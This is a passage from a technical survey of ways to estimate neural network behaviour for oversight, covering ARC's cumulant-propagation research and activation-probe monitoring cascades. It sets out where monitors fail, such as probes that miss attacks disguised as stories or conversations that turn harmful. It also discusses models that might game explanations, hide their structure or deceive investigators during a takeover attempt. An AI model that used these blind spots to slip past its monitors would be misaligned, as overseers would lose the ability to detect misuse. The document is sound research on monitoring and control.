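The method works well on wide networks because each unit sums hundreds of activations. With random weights, these sums are nearly normal, so the cumulants that the method drops are small. At order K, the largest table of cumulants for a network of width n has nᴷ entries, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. For a width of 256, that table has 65,536 entries at order 2 and 16.8 million at order 3. From order 3 upwards, compressing the largest table cuts computation by a factor of about n without changing the result.

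Getting the error to shrink like this took two adjustments, without which it stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. Cutting the series short does little harm for the covariance between two different neurons, which is typically about 1/√n (0.06 at width 256), but a lot for a neuron's variance, which is about 1. ARC's algorithm therefore treats entries with a repeated neuron separately. When K is odd, it also tracks one extra number, so even the K = 1 version follows the total variance as well as the means.

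### Results on random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that the best version beats sampling when the network is wide enough. They consider MLPs with random weights and standard normal inputs. For a squared error of ε², the running times grow as follows:

sampling: n²/ε²
cumulant propagation: n/ε²

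The method is therefore faster by a factor of the width, up to constants. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers, and tolerances where ε² is at most about 1/n². For looser tolerances, the proof shows only that the method is no slower than sampling.

The experiments used ReLU networks and compared the estimates with averages over 17 billion samples. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. In some four-layer cases, they reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight layers, the version with K = 4 did worse than sampling.

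Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If the constant is 1, the bound for four layers at order 3 is (4/256)³, or one part in 262,000. The same number of operations would allow 5,695 samples, which would give an error of one part in 5,695. The predicted advantage over sampling is therefore 46-fold, well within the measured range. Doubling the number of layers makes the bound eight times as large, so the advantage disappears quickly in deeper networks.

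These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise the code. Steps that add little to the operation count take up most of the running time, so better code should reduce it.

### Rare events

An overseer might care about this work mainly because it could help estimate the probability of rare events. If an event has probability p, the typical relative error of an estimate from N samples is about 1/√(pN). When p is below 1/N, this error exceeds 100%, and always guessing zero would be more accurate. Cumulant propagation instead gives an approximate distribution, including its tails. For example, a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds 3 with probability 0.13%, which one can calculate without observing any such value.

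Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the last ReLU with a check of whether the value exceeds 3. Using as many operations as running N = 5,695 samples would take, the method sometimes achieved a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N, or about one in 570,000. By the formula above, sampling would have an error of about 1,000% at that probability. The method outperformed sampling and three other alternatives until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

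The event in this test is a single number in a random network crossing a threshold. A hidden trigger in a trained network would be much harder to estimate, because it depends on structure that random networks don't have.

A developer could also train a network to lower such an estimate. A very rare dangerous event may never occur in ordinary training, so the network may not learn to avoid it. An estimate from the weights could still include the event. So far, Wu and colleagues have only used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

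### Deeper networks

ARC has run a contest to improve its methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) reports that these methods "break down as the depth grows". Contestants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate the average outputs within a fixed compute budget, by any method, including sampling.

The networks in the first prize round were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), from the contest's host, AIcrowd, says that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. For the second round, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give cumulant methods a better chance.

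*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of published entries, gives some reasons. The advantage of third-order propagation fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. One entrant found that errors in the estimated means neither shrank nor grew from layer to layer, so they accumulated over all 32 layers. Some entrants had more success using propagation to reduce the noise in a sampled estimate, which in one case cut the error by a factor of 2.4. The survey doesn't cover the leading entries, because their creators published nothing.

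### Advice for trained networks

Training creates specific dependencies between activations, and these can be of high order. Suppose nine neurons independently take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, and a tenth is always their product. Any nine of the ten are independent, so the dependency shows up only in a tenth-order cumulant. At width 256, a full table of tenth-order cumulants would have about 10²⁴ entries, but someone who already knew which ten neurons were involved could specify them in ten bytes.

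ARC calls such hints "advice" and wants to collect them during training. It compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a random network, because every network starts out random, and the inductive step is to update the advice after each training step. A second algorithm would run alongside training, with access to the same data and random choices, and build up the explanation as the network trains. ARC thinks this should take at most a constant factor times the compute of training. If it took the same amount, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

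Nobody has yet found a way to estimate an ordinary trained network's behaviour from its weights using a chosen amount of compute. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights.

*ARC's AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how hard the problem is even without the billions of parameters in a language model. Some of the networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the smallest of these, with 10 parameters and a list of two numbers, ARC estimated the accuracy to within one part in 13,000 using a handful of operations. For one with 32 parameters, ARC's estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. The next one that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that some of its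 16 neurons track running maximums, but could not turn this into an adequate estimate of its accuracy. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

The input distribution is another gap, since nobody has a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn this distribution from samples because the world, unlike the model, was not trained in a way that rewards looking good to people. The model would still need a mechanistic analysis. ARC's researcher says ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

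### Could a network hide its structure?

Cryptography provides a serious objection to any method that reads weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique rewrites a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from the code beyond the program's inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless.

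In reply, ARC proposes to watch training and record each structure as it enters the weights, before anything can hide it. This seems reasonable if the developer cooperates, but an auditor who receives only the finished weights cannot use the method. Someone also has to collect the advice during training, because it may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

An overseer would also have to trust the advice. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An algorithm with access to the search can include this fact in its advice, but it can't give a short proof. ARC accepts unverifiable advice as long as the algorithm that produces it is reliable on average over training runs. Requiring the estimator to verify the advice could multiply the running time by the size of the network, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.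 An outside overseer who got the advice from a developer would need some other reason to believe it.

### Christiano's return and the criticisms

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was coming back as executive director to advance this agenda. He sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before broadly superhuman AI, and considers ARC the most promising single backup. He describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less likely than not.

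Overall, he estimates a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to lower the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the agenda fails, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

One commenter argued that alignment depends on what people want and on the situation, so no one can tell from an explanation of the computation which behaviour counts as misaligned. ARC's researcher concedes much of this in his own account and calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC's current work covers only questions with precise definitions, such as how often a program outputs 1.

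Another reader asked what a successful explanation of a chess program would look like if no human could read it. ARC replied that the explanation would give a lower estimated chance of winning in games where the program isn't trying to win, though it would never contain a statement that the program isn't trying. Similarly, an overseer could ask how likely an investigation of an incident would be to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should jump if the model were attempting a takeover. ARC admits that this fails if the model could deceive the investigators too.

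A third objection was that models might learn to game the explanations, as they can game behavioural tests. ARC answered that a model can control its behaviour on the training inputs, but a mechanistic estimate also depends on how it would behave on other inputs. ARC would still have to show that its algorithms work on a model that is trying to fool them. It has no such algorithm for trained networks yet, so nobody can test this answer.

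One commenter also pointed out that short explanations of AI systems' abilities could help developers build more capable systems. Another called the agenda a bet on P = NP, the unproved idea that any solution easy to check is also easy to find. ARC replied that the agenda might well fail, but that this has little to do with P = NP. The comparison is still relevant to Christiano's second bet, because an explanation could exist for every network and still take far too much compute to find.

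## How should a fixed compute budget be divided between coarse and fine models?

Compute used to build a surrogate can't be used to run the full network. An overseer with a fixed budget therefore has to decide whether to build a surrogate, how many cases to run on each model, and which cases to pass from a coarse model to a finer one.

### Repaying the building cost

Suppose a surrogate takes B units of compute to build and s units to run on each case, while the full network takes c units per case. With the surrogate, n cases take B + ns units. Without it, they take nc. The surrogate saves compute once

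n > B / (c − s)

If building the surrogate takes B = 1,000,000 units of compute, and each case takes c = 100 units on the full network and s = 1 on the surrogate, the surrogate saves as much compute as it took to build over about 10,100 cases. If a share r of the cases must also go to the full network, the average saving per case falls to (1 − r)c − s. At r = 50%, recovering the compute used to build the surrogate takes about 20,400 cases. At r = 99%, the saving is zero, so that compute is never recovered.

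Wide transcoders take more compute to run than the parts they replace, so using them never recovers the compute it took to build them. The same formula applies to the reading time they save, with hours in place of operations.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations while the network runs and outputs a score, for example for harmful intent. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with only about 350,000 parameters, but it was trained on over a million pieces of conversation, each labelled using several language model calls. Suppose each label took five calls, and each call took as much compute as having a language model check one conversation. Labelling would then take as much compute as checking 5 million conversations. A company with a million conversations a day would save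 that much compute in five days by using the probe instead of the language model. An auditor with 100,000 transcripts would use 50 times as much compute on labelling as on checking every transcript with the language model.

A probe can also be used only a limited number of times because, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out, it depends on how one version of a network represents things. If the developer updates the network every month, the probe may have only a month to save as much compute as it took to build. Rebuilding it should take much less compute than starting from nothing, though, because the labels apply to the text and can be reused when the activations change. Alfano and colleagues got their activations by running recorded conversations through their network, including some that other models had produced. They could presumably do the same with the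 next version.

Building a probe can also take much more compute when it has to cover a wider range of inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that training on texts of up to a million tokens took 22 times as much compute, mainly because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. They got nearly the same accuracy by changing the probe's design and training it only on short texts.

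### How large does an adequate description have to be?

The compute needed to build a probe is easy to estimate, but researchers disagree even about the order of magnitude needed to build a surrogate that explains how a network works.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* starts from the hope that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model. For GPT-3, an explanation of why "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together could then use up to 175 billion parameters. No human could read an explanation that large, but a computer could search for it while the model trains.

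ARC then gives a counterexample to this hope. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, which take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Explaining some regularity in the grid may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells, so the explanation can be larger than the rules. But such a pattern matters only if it appears often enough to have an effect, so a search that simulates as many random cells as the model does should also find it. ARC conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the model. It considers this plausible but has neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

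Even if the conjecture is true, the limit on the explanation's compute is high. Training a network on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running it on one. If a network was trained on 10 trillion tokens and explaining it took as much compute as training it, the explanation would have to save the compute of running the network on 30 trillion tokens to break even. The developer of a popular chatbot might run it on that many tokens, but an outside auditor would not. However, ARC isn't trying to save compute.

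There is a similar dispute about size in the comments under Lee Sharkey's *sparsify a mechanistic interpretability research agenda*, which proposed using sparse autoencoders to rewrite networks in a more interpretable form. One commenter argued that a full explanation can't be much smaller than the network, so a ten-terabyte model would need a "model manual" about as large, equal to 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Human concepts might shorten this by a factor of 100, to 100,000 copies, or a system might write only the pages someone asks for.

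Sharkey agreed with the estimate but replied that AI systems could do the reading, and that most purposes need only part of the manual. Auditing a model for deception might mean explaining just 0.0001% of the network. At ten terabytes, that comes to 10 megabytes, or about ten copies of *Moby-Dick*, which a small team could read. The percentage is only an illustration, and someone would still have to find the right 10 megabytes in the ten terabytes. Sharkey also thought that other purposes, such as developing interpretability methods that survive further training, might require explaining nearly everything.

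Another commenter questioned whether sparse autoencoders shorten the description at all, since they add features and increase the loss. If a higher loss is acceptable, training a smaller model would also shorten the description. Sharkey answered that the description should cover the network together with the data it processes. A smaller network with the same performance would pack more computations into each neuron, so a description of what it does with all the data would be about as long as before. Sharkey had no formal definition of this length when asked for one. A third commenter suggested using the length of a formal proof, as the work on compact proofs does.

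A smaller model trained on the same text may not share this network's faults, although the objection about such a model is a good one if the only goal is to predict text.

The first commenter also offered to bet that small changes to sparse autoencoders would not produce short, readable explanations that recover over 75% of a model's training compute. The results so far favour the commenter's position. The parameter decomposition described earlier recovered 12% with only its important pieces switched on.

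ARC and the commenters are partly discussing different resource demands. A ten-terabyte explanation could work well for an algorithm that estimates how often a model fails, but be useless to a person. An overseer should therefore decide who or what will use the surrogate before estimating how much compute building it will take.

### Splitting a measurement between two models

Once a surrogate exists, it can reduce the cost of measuring the full network even if its answers are biased. Let f be some number that the full network gives for each input, such as the probability of refusing a request, and let g be the surrogate's version of it. Then

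average of f = average of g + average of (f − g)

For any surrogate g of a network f, the average of f equals the average of g plus the average of f − g. Estimating the average of g requires running only the surrogate, which takes little compute. Estimating the average of f − g requires running both models on the same inputs, but if the surrogate follows the network closely, the difference varies little and a few runs are enough. Applied mathematicians call this method multilevel Monte Carlo.

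The average of n independent samples has a variance of V/n, where V is the variance of one sample. Let V₀ and C₀ be the variance and cost of one surrogate run, and V₁ and C₁ those of one paired run, which gives f − g. With separate samples for the two averages, the estimate has a variance of V₀/n₀ + V₁/n₁ and costs n₀C₀ + n₁C₁. The cheapest way to reach a given variance is to make each number of runs proportional to √(V/C), which gives

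lowest cost = (√(V₀C₀) + √(V₁C₁))² / (variance of the estimate)

Suppose a surrogate run takes 1 unit of compute and a full run takes 100, so a paired run takes 101. Each model's output has a variance of 1, and the difference between the two outputs has a variance of 0.04. For a typical error of 0.01, the variance of the estimate has to be 0.0001.

| Method | Runs | Cost per run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
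| Full network alone | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Surrogate part | 30,100 | 1 | 30,100 |
| Paired part | 599 | 101 | 60,500 |

The surrogate and paired parts together use 90,600 units of compute, about an eleventh of what the full network alone would use. Although there are only 599 paired runs, they take up two thirds of this compute.

The saving depends heavily on how closely the two models move together:

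| Variance of the difference | Correlation between the models | Cost compared with the full network alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 66% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 122% |

With a surrogate whose correlation is 0.5, this method uses more compute than ignoring the surrogate. A surrogate that is always 0.3 too high would be ideal, because the difference never varies and a single paired run would correct it. An overseer should therefore choose a surrogate for this purpose by the variance of its error, not the size.

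A graded approximation with more levels can save more. Suppose there is also a middle level that costs 10 per run. Its difference from the coarse level has a variance of 0.036, and the full network's difference from it has a variance of 0.004. The sum inside the brackets now has three terms:

√(1 × 1) + √(0.036 × 11) + √(0.004 × 110) = 2.29

Its square is 5.3, compared with 9.1 for two levels, so the compute required falls to about a nineteenth of what the full network alone would take. This leaves out the compute used to build the middle level, which, like any other surrogate, has to save more than it took to build.

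### Rare failures that the surrogate misses

The surrogate saves no compute when a rare failure occurs only in the full network. Let f be 1 when the full network fails and 0 otherwise, and define g the same way for the surrogate. Suppose the full network fails on one input in a million and the surrogate never fails. Then g is always 0 and f − g is just f, so the estimate depends entirely on the paired runs. Estimating the failure rate to within about 50% takes 4 million full runs, or 400 million units of compute. With the surrogate, it takes 4 million paired runs, or 404 million units.

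In practice the result could be much worse than a wasted 4 million, because nobody knows the variance of the difference beforehand. The overseer has to estimate it from the first paired runs. In 599 runs, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure is 0.06%. Otherwise every difference is zero, the estimated variance is zero, and the formula recommends no further full runs. The overseer would report a failure rate of zero with apparently perfect precision. (The confidence bounds described earlier avoid this mistake, but only by requiring many more runs.)

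A surrogate that reproduces some of the failures does help. If it has no false alarms, the costs compare as follows:

| Share of failures the surrogate reproduces | Cost compared with the full network alone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 101% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 4% |

To measure this share, however, the overseer must already have found a good number of failures.

The surrogate can also pick out suspicious inputs. If it flags 1% of inputs and all the failures are among them, the overseer could run the surrogate on 4 million inputs and the full network on only the 40,000 flagged ones. This would take as much compute as 8 million surrogate runs, instead of 400 million, but it assumes that the other 99% of inputs contain no failures. Checking those inputs for a one-in-a-million failure would still take about 3 million runs of the full network. A surrogate can greatly reduce the compute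 needed to find known kinds of failure, but checking for the kinds it misses takes about as much compute as it would without the surrogate.

### Passing cases from a probe to a language model

Monitors face a decision about each case instead of an average over many. The usual design is a cascade, in which a cheap monitor scores every case and passes some of them to an expensive one. If the cheap monitor costs s, the expensive one costs m, and a share r of cases is passed on, then

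cost per case = s + r · m

A cascade runs a coarse monitor on every input and passes a fraction r of the inputs to a fine monitor. If the coarse monitor uses s compute per input and the fine monitor uses m, the cascade uses less compute than running the fine monitor on everything as long as r is below 1 − s/m. When s is very small compared with r · m, the cascade uses about r · m per input, so reducing s further saves almost nothing more.

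In most recent cascades, the monitor that uses less compute is an activation probe, and the one that uses more is a language model that reads the text. A probe approximates a judgement about the network or its input, such as "this request is harmful", and that judgement usually comes from whoever labelled the training data. The probe is not a surrogate of the network, so changing a value inside it doesn't show what the network would do. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) adds that a probe is no evidence about what causes the network's behaviour, even if it improves predictions.

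*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o produced the training examples and labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for "high-stakes". The probes were about as good as medium-sized language models and used about a millionth of the compute. But with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model.

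Their cascade works in three steps:

1. Score every case with the probe and find the median score.
2. Send the k% of cases closest to the median to the language model.
3. For those cases, average the two scores. For all others, keep the probe's score.

Running one fine-tuned language model on only 40% of the cases worked as well as running it on all of them. The formula gives 0.4m for the compute this takes, a 2.5-fold reduction, which matches the two- to threefold reductions that McKenzie and colleagues report. The probe uses a million times less compute than the language model, but this hardly affects the total because the language model still does nearly all the computation. The cascade came close to the strongest language model with much less compute, but didn't beat it.

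Half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the median score lay near the boundary between the two groups. In ordinary traffic, where perhaps one case in a hundred is high-stakes, the median case would be entirely harmless, and using the median score to choose cases would send the wrong ones to the fine model.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on a probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, decides the cases in between. They chose the thresholds to minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This cascade had a lower error than either monitor alone when it sent 8% of prompts to Flash. It could also have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

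These two figures aren't quite consistent, because 8% of prompts would normally take about a twelfth of the compute. The smaller figure may come from other thresholds, or the cascade may send mostly short prompts to the finer model. The error bars are also wide enough that most of the differences between settings could be due to chance.

A cascade can beat both of its monitors because they make different mistakes. The share of attacks missed varies a great deal by type:

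| Type of attack | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Flash could correct many of the probe's misses in the last two rows, but only where the probe's score is uncertain. If the probe confidently scores a disguised attack as harmless, Flash never receives it.

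### A probe with adjustable depth

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a graded series into the probe itself. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts as a linear probe and adds terms of higher and higher degree. If z is the list of the network's activations, averaged over the prompt, the score up to degree n is

score = w₀ + wᵀz + Σ (k = 2 to n) Σ (r = 1 to R) λₖᵣ · (uₖᵣᵀz)ᵏ

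Here w, u and λ are learned. The quadratic term can respond to pairs of activations that matter only in combination, which a linear probe can't do. Oldfield and colleagues train one degree at a time and freeze the earlier terms, so the score is usable after every degree. When they trained all the terms together, stopping at a lower degree often gave poor results.

At run time, one can fix the degree or let it depend on the prompt. If it depends on the prompt, the classifier converts the score into a probability after adding each term and stops once the probability is below a threshold τ or above 1 − τ.

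With R = 64, each extra term takes about 64 times as much computation as the linear probe, so evaluating all five degrees takes about 257 times as much (1 + 4 × 64). If only one prompt in a hundred needed all five and the rest stopped at the linear probe, the average would be about 3.6 times as much. Oldfield and colleagues found that stopping early often performed about as well as the full polynomial while using little more computation than the linear probe.

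However, the levels differ little in accuracy. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts found with the share of alarms that are correct:

| Network | Linear probe | Five degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2% | 84.5% |

The gains were larger for some categories of harmful prompt, up to 10%, but adding a term sometimes lowered the score. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier study, argue against using F1 for this purpose because F1 depends on how common harmful cases are, and benchmarks contain far more of them than real traffic.

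The compute saved by stopping early is also tiny. For a network with 5,000 activations per layer, the full polynomial needs about 1.3 million multiplications per prompt, while a network with 27 billion parameters needs 27 billion per token. An overseer who already has the activations has little reason to skip any term that improves accuracy. The design would be more useful if someone extended it to levels that use substantial amounts of compute, with a language model as the last level.

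### Comparisons from autumn 2026

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes and text monitors on the same responses from Qwen2.5-32B. The best text monitor, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, needed about 760,000 times as many extra operations as a probe but was slightly more accurate. It scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the best probe.

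Probes take little compute only if the monitored network is already running and the monitor can read its activations. An outside overseer who has only the text would have to run it through the 32-billion-parameter network again, which takes about eight times as much arithmetic as using the text monitor, Qwen3Guard.

The probes' thresholds were also less reliable. Guan and colleagues set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless responses in a calibration set. On the test set, Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6% of harmless responses and the most accurate probe flagged 19%. If a cascade passes every flagged case to the language model, an overseer who budgeted for 5% would need nearly four times as much compute for that model.

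Alfano and colleagues got a better result for probes. Their probe reads the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, and updates a small memory after every token. With both monitors calibrated to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful pieces of conversation, while a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. Some of this advantage may come from training the probe on the same kind of labels that the test used. The probe reduced Beam's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but it needed an extra processor.

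The cost of a text monitor also depends on how much it rereads. Pramod and colleagues calculate the cost of each check by multiplying the numbers of tokens read and written by their respective prices, then add up the costs of all checks. In a conversation with 72 messages of 200 tokens each, reading every message once takes 14,400 tokens. Rereading the whole conversation after every message takes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 72), or 525,600 tokens, which is 36.5 times as many. A probe with a memory, like the one for Beam, does the same amount of work for each token however long the conversation gets.

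### Harmless cases use most of the budget

Since misuse is rare, the share of cases passed on depends almost entirely on false alarms. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and a probe flags 93% of the harmful ones and 5% of the others. The share passed on is

r = 0.001 × 0.93 + 0.999 × 0.05 = 5.1%

Only 1.8% of the flagged conversations are harmful, so halving the false alarms would nearly halve the compute the second monitor uses, while finding more of the harmful conversations would hardly change it. Pramod and colleagues therefore set the budget as a limit on the share of harmless conversations flagged, which a company can measure without knowing how common misuse is.

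An overseer should also keep part of the budget for cases that the probe did not flag. Suppose there are a million conversations and enough compute to check 60,000 with the language model. The overseer could check the 50,000 with the highest probe scores and a random 10,000 of the other 950,000. If the language model finds no harmful conversations in the random sample, the rate of harmful conversations it can recognise is probably below 3 in 10,000 among those the probe did not flag. The probe could still have missed up to 285 of these, plus any that the language model would also fail to recognise.

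## When can a partial model be trusted?

A surrogate that agrees with the target network on 99.9% of inputs can still miss every case of a behaviour that occurs on one input in a thousand. If the two models disagree on a fraction d of inputs, and the behaviour occurs on a fraction b, the surrogate could miss up to d/b of the behaviour's cases.

An overseer who can accept missing one case in ten must therefore show that the disagreement rate is below b/10. If n random checks all agree, the disagreement rate is probably below 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce n agreements only 5% of the time.

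| How often the behaviour occurs | Highest acceptable disagreement | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

Every check also runs the target network. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, the checks take ten times as many runs as an overseer would need for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour directly. They could be worthwhile for a surrogate that will then monitor billions of inputs, but not for a single audit.

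Testing a surrogate takes far fewer checks if the overseer already has examples of the behaviour. If the surrogate reproduces 30 out of 30 known cases, it probably misses fewer than 10% of cases of that kind. This estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of cases.

Published checks are often much smaller than the table requires. One of Mao and colleagues' replacement models chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time, on 50 prompts for each stage of the task at each model size. That is enough for their purpose of comparing common circuits across model sizes. But a replacement model that disagrees with the original 1.3% of the time could miss any behaviour rarer than one in 77, and even perfect agreement on 50 prompts would only show that the disagreement rate is probably below 6%.

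### Simplified transformers on new inputs

The arithmetic assumes that the checked inputs are a random sample of those the surrogate will later receive. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when this assumption fails. They trained small transformers on Dyck languages, which are sets of balanced strings of several types of bracket. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

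Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention heads. One method kept only the leading singular vectors, the directions along which a head's internal values varied most on the training data. Another grouped the values into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. When the simplified model kept only four dimensions, it agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had occurred in training, but less often on new patterns.

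In another simplified version, each token drew information only from the token it attended to most. This version was more accurate than the original network on strings nested more deeply than any in training, so an overseer who studied it would have overestimated how well the network handled deep nesting.

The same gap appeared in a model trained to complete Java code. With one attention head simplified, the model made the same prediction as the original 75% of the time on familiar code and 61% of the time on programming languages that were new to it. But the gap did not appear on more deeply nested Java code, or on a test called "add jump", where a model trained on the command "jump" only by itself has to follow it in longer commands. Presumably, new inputs reduce agreement only when processing them depends on something the simplification removed.

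A surrogate that scores well on familiar data can still miss most of the variance in new data. Suppose that a network's internal values vary in two directions, A and B, and the surrogate keeps only A. On familiar data, A has a variance of 1 and B has a variance of 0.01, so the surrogate loses about 1% of the total. If A has a variance of 0.5 on new data and B has a variance of 1, the surrogate loses about 67%.

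Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, proved a general version of this for sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They measure the distance Δ between the main directions of the new data and the main directions that the dictionary covers. The avoidable part of the loss then lies between two limits:

½γΔ² ≤ avoidable loss ≤ ½βΔ²

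Here γ is the difference in variance between the weakest direction that the best surrogate keeps and the strongest one it drops, and β is the difference in variance between the strongest and weakest directions overall. In the example, Δ² is 2, and γ and β are both 0.5, so the avoidable loss is exactly 0.5. The surrogate loses 1, while the best single direction would have lost 0.5.

To fix this, Lim and colleagues rotate the dictionary towards the new directions and then refit it, which needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations and no further training. On prompts designed to cause hallucinations, using a GPT-2 transcoder as the surrogate changed the loss by 0.047 before refitting and by 0.001 after. Refitting took half a second. Retraining the transcoder on 100 million tokens instead increased the change in loss to 0.28. The benefit of refitting was much smaller for an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B,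 where the change in loss fell only from 0.065 to 0.060.

A dictionary can cover the right directions but be worse at identifying the most important features. When Lim and colleagues rotated the dictionary without refitting it, Δ fell from 7.6 to zero, but the score for the effect of removing the 32 top-ranked features also fell, from 0.74 to 0.44 (higher is better). With the refit, that score rose to 0.96, although Δ was no longer zero.

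Other experiments found failures on inputs that differed from the training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers on ordinary text and tested them on eight altered datasets, such as one with the text in another language. Classifiers that used autoencoder features often did worse than those that used raw activations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), both autoencoders and linear probes failed on combinations of features that the researchers had withheld from training.

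### Do the steps have to match?

One response to these failures is to require more than matching outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also closely match the network's activations at every layer. Causal abstraction has a similar requirement, but its coarse model can skip layers and its tests use interventions.

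The argument for the stricter standard is that a surrogate can get the right outputs by memorising or taking shortcuts, which may stop working on unfamiliar data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this point to Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, and describes a possible remedy called Jacobian matching, which trains a transcoder to match the original layer's slopes as well as its outputs. This addresses a real weakness, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the two sets of slopes. But slopes that match on the training data could still differ elsewhere.

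Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition has the same limit, because it applies only over a stated distribution of data. An explanation can match every step on familiar inputs and still fail on new ones. The definition also doesn't set how close a match has to be, because that depends on what the explanation is for.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that correct predictions don't always need a correct mechanism. In its experiment, 270 small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid string in training had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, and every invalid string failed both conditions. A network could therefore score perfectly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. Finding out which rule it learned requires a new kind of string, such as ")(", which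 has equal numbers of each bracket but isn't properly nested.

Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would apply to new strings from its attention patterns on familiar ones. Networks with a head that marked nesting violations were more likely to check the nesting on new strings. When they forced attention to be even, networks with one type of these heads got worse at the nesting rule. Networks with another type got better, which showed that those heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence predicted it.

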